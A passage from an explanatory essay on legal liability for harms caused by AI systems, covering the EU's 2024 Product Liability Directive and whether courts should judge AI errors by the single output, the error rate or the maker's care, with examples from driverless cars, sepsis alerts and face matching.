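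The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results, thresholds and the score the system gave a particular image. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. That might cover a car that drives into a clearly visible pedestrian, but probably not software that misses a faint tumour.

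In technically complex cases, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it. This could help someone injured by a neural network, since even its makers may be unable to say which parameters caused an error. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. If a detector's false alarm were a defect and police then injured a pupil, the maker could not reduce the pupil's compensation by pointing to the officers' mistakes.

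The main limitation is the type of damage covered. The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. Patients whom the cost-predicting hospital software ranked too low could not claim for the discrimination itself. Someone jailed after a false face match could claim for a resulting psychological illness, but probably not for the lost months alone. (The ruling in Osorio's case concerned the police, and did not consider whether the software was defective.)

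The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which left products placed on the market that day uncovered, because the old directive applies only to earlier ones. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out the change, and the official correction appeared in May 2026. Systems already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial modification may bring one under the new rules. According to the directive's preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification.

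Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Missing the deadline would matter because, under EU case law, an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts would instead have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allowed.

### One certain error and an acceptable average

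Suppose driverless cars travel 10 billion kilometres and injure 50 pedestrians because of misclassifications, while human drivers would have injured 100 over the same distance (both injury figures are invented). The driverless cars are safer on average, but some of the 50 people they injured would have been unharmed with a human at the wheel, just as an updated model gets some inputs wrong that the old one got right. A court could judge these people's claims by the individual output, the error rate, or the care the maker took.

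Judging by the single output would compensate all 50 victims. The best argument for this is that the maker expected about 50 injuries and could spread their cost, whereas the victims could not. If each injury cost €1 million, full compensation would add half a cent to the price of each kilometre. The European Union gives a similar reason for no-fault liability, which it calls the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

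In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court ruled that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective under the law that implemented the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Patients had caught the virus from transfusions. Doctors knew that some bags of blood carried it, but for part of the period they had no test to tell which. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He also rejected the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, because the risk was already known. On that reasoning, a maker that publishes its classifier's error rate could not use the defence for an ordinary misclassification.

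The comparison with blood is weak in one respect, because an infected bag differs from the other bags, while every copy of a model is the same, including the one in the vehicle that hit a pedestrian. Treating every wrong output as a defect would also have odd results for systems that can reduce one kind of error only by making more of another. At least three in four of the newer sepsis alerts are false and would count as defects, but more patients might die if a hospital turned the alerts off.

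Judging by the rate avoids this problem. Its supporters can argue that without the machine, a person who also makes mistakes would often do the job, and that liability which kept the safer cars off the road would lead to another 50 injuries. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a benchmark of this kind, requiring safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the High Court also moved away from the reasoning in the blood case. It ruled against the patients, holding that a metal hip implant's known tendency to harm some of them was not in itself a defect, and asked whether the implant was less safe overall than the public was entitled to expect.

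An average can hide a group of people who face a much higher risk, such as the wheelchair users in Kästner's example of the train detector. A court could compare error rates for each group, but it would need far more data. If human drivers injured one pedestrian in a given group every 100 million kilometres, a maker's cars would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without such an injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. A new software release might make part of that evidence outdated. For some tasks, such as comparing one face with 19 million photographs, no human benchmark exists.

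The third approach is to ask what the maker could reasonably have done differently. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law uses this kind of test for design defects, based on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The approach is attractive because it focuses on choices people can change. In the Tempe crash, a court could ask why Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history and delayed emergency braking, without having to decide how well a classifier should recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

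Under a negligence rule, a careful maker would owe nothing to a person its car injured, and that person would need expensive experts to show that the maker was careless. Judges would also have few firm rules to measure care against, because ISO considers detailed requirements for automotive AI impossible for now.

Each test is strongest for a different kind of decision. A regulator considering a recall needs to know the rate and pattern of errors, because one wrong output is weak evidence of future risk. For compensation, the single-output test is most persuasive when the victim is a bystander, such as a pedestrian who neither chose the driverless car nor saved money by using it. It is less persuasive when a patient gets an unnecessary blood test because of an alert system that also protects them from sepsis.

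The EU directive does not commit courts to any one of these tests. The preamble refers to the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, which seems to favour judging a product by its error rate rather than by one victim's experience. Yet the rules on obvious malfunctions and on products meant to prevent damage give weight to the individual failure. In many cases the burden of proof may matter more than the definition. If a car hits a pedestrian in plain view and the court presumes a defect, the maker will have to show that the car was as safe as people were entitled to expect.
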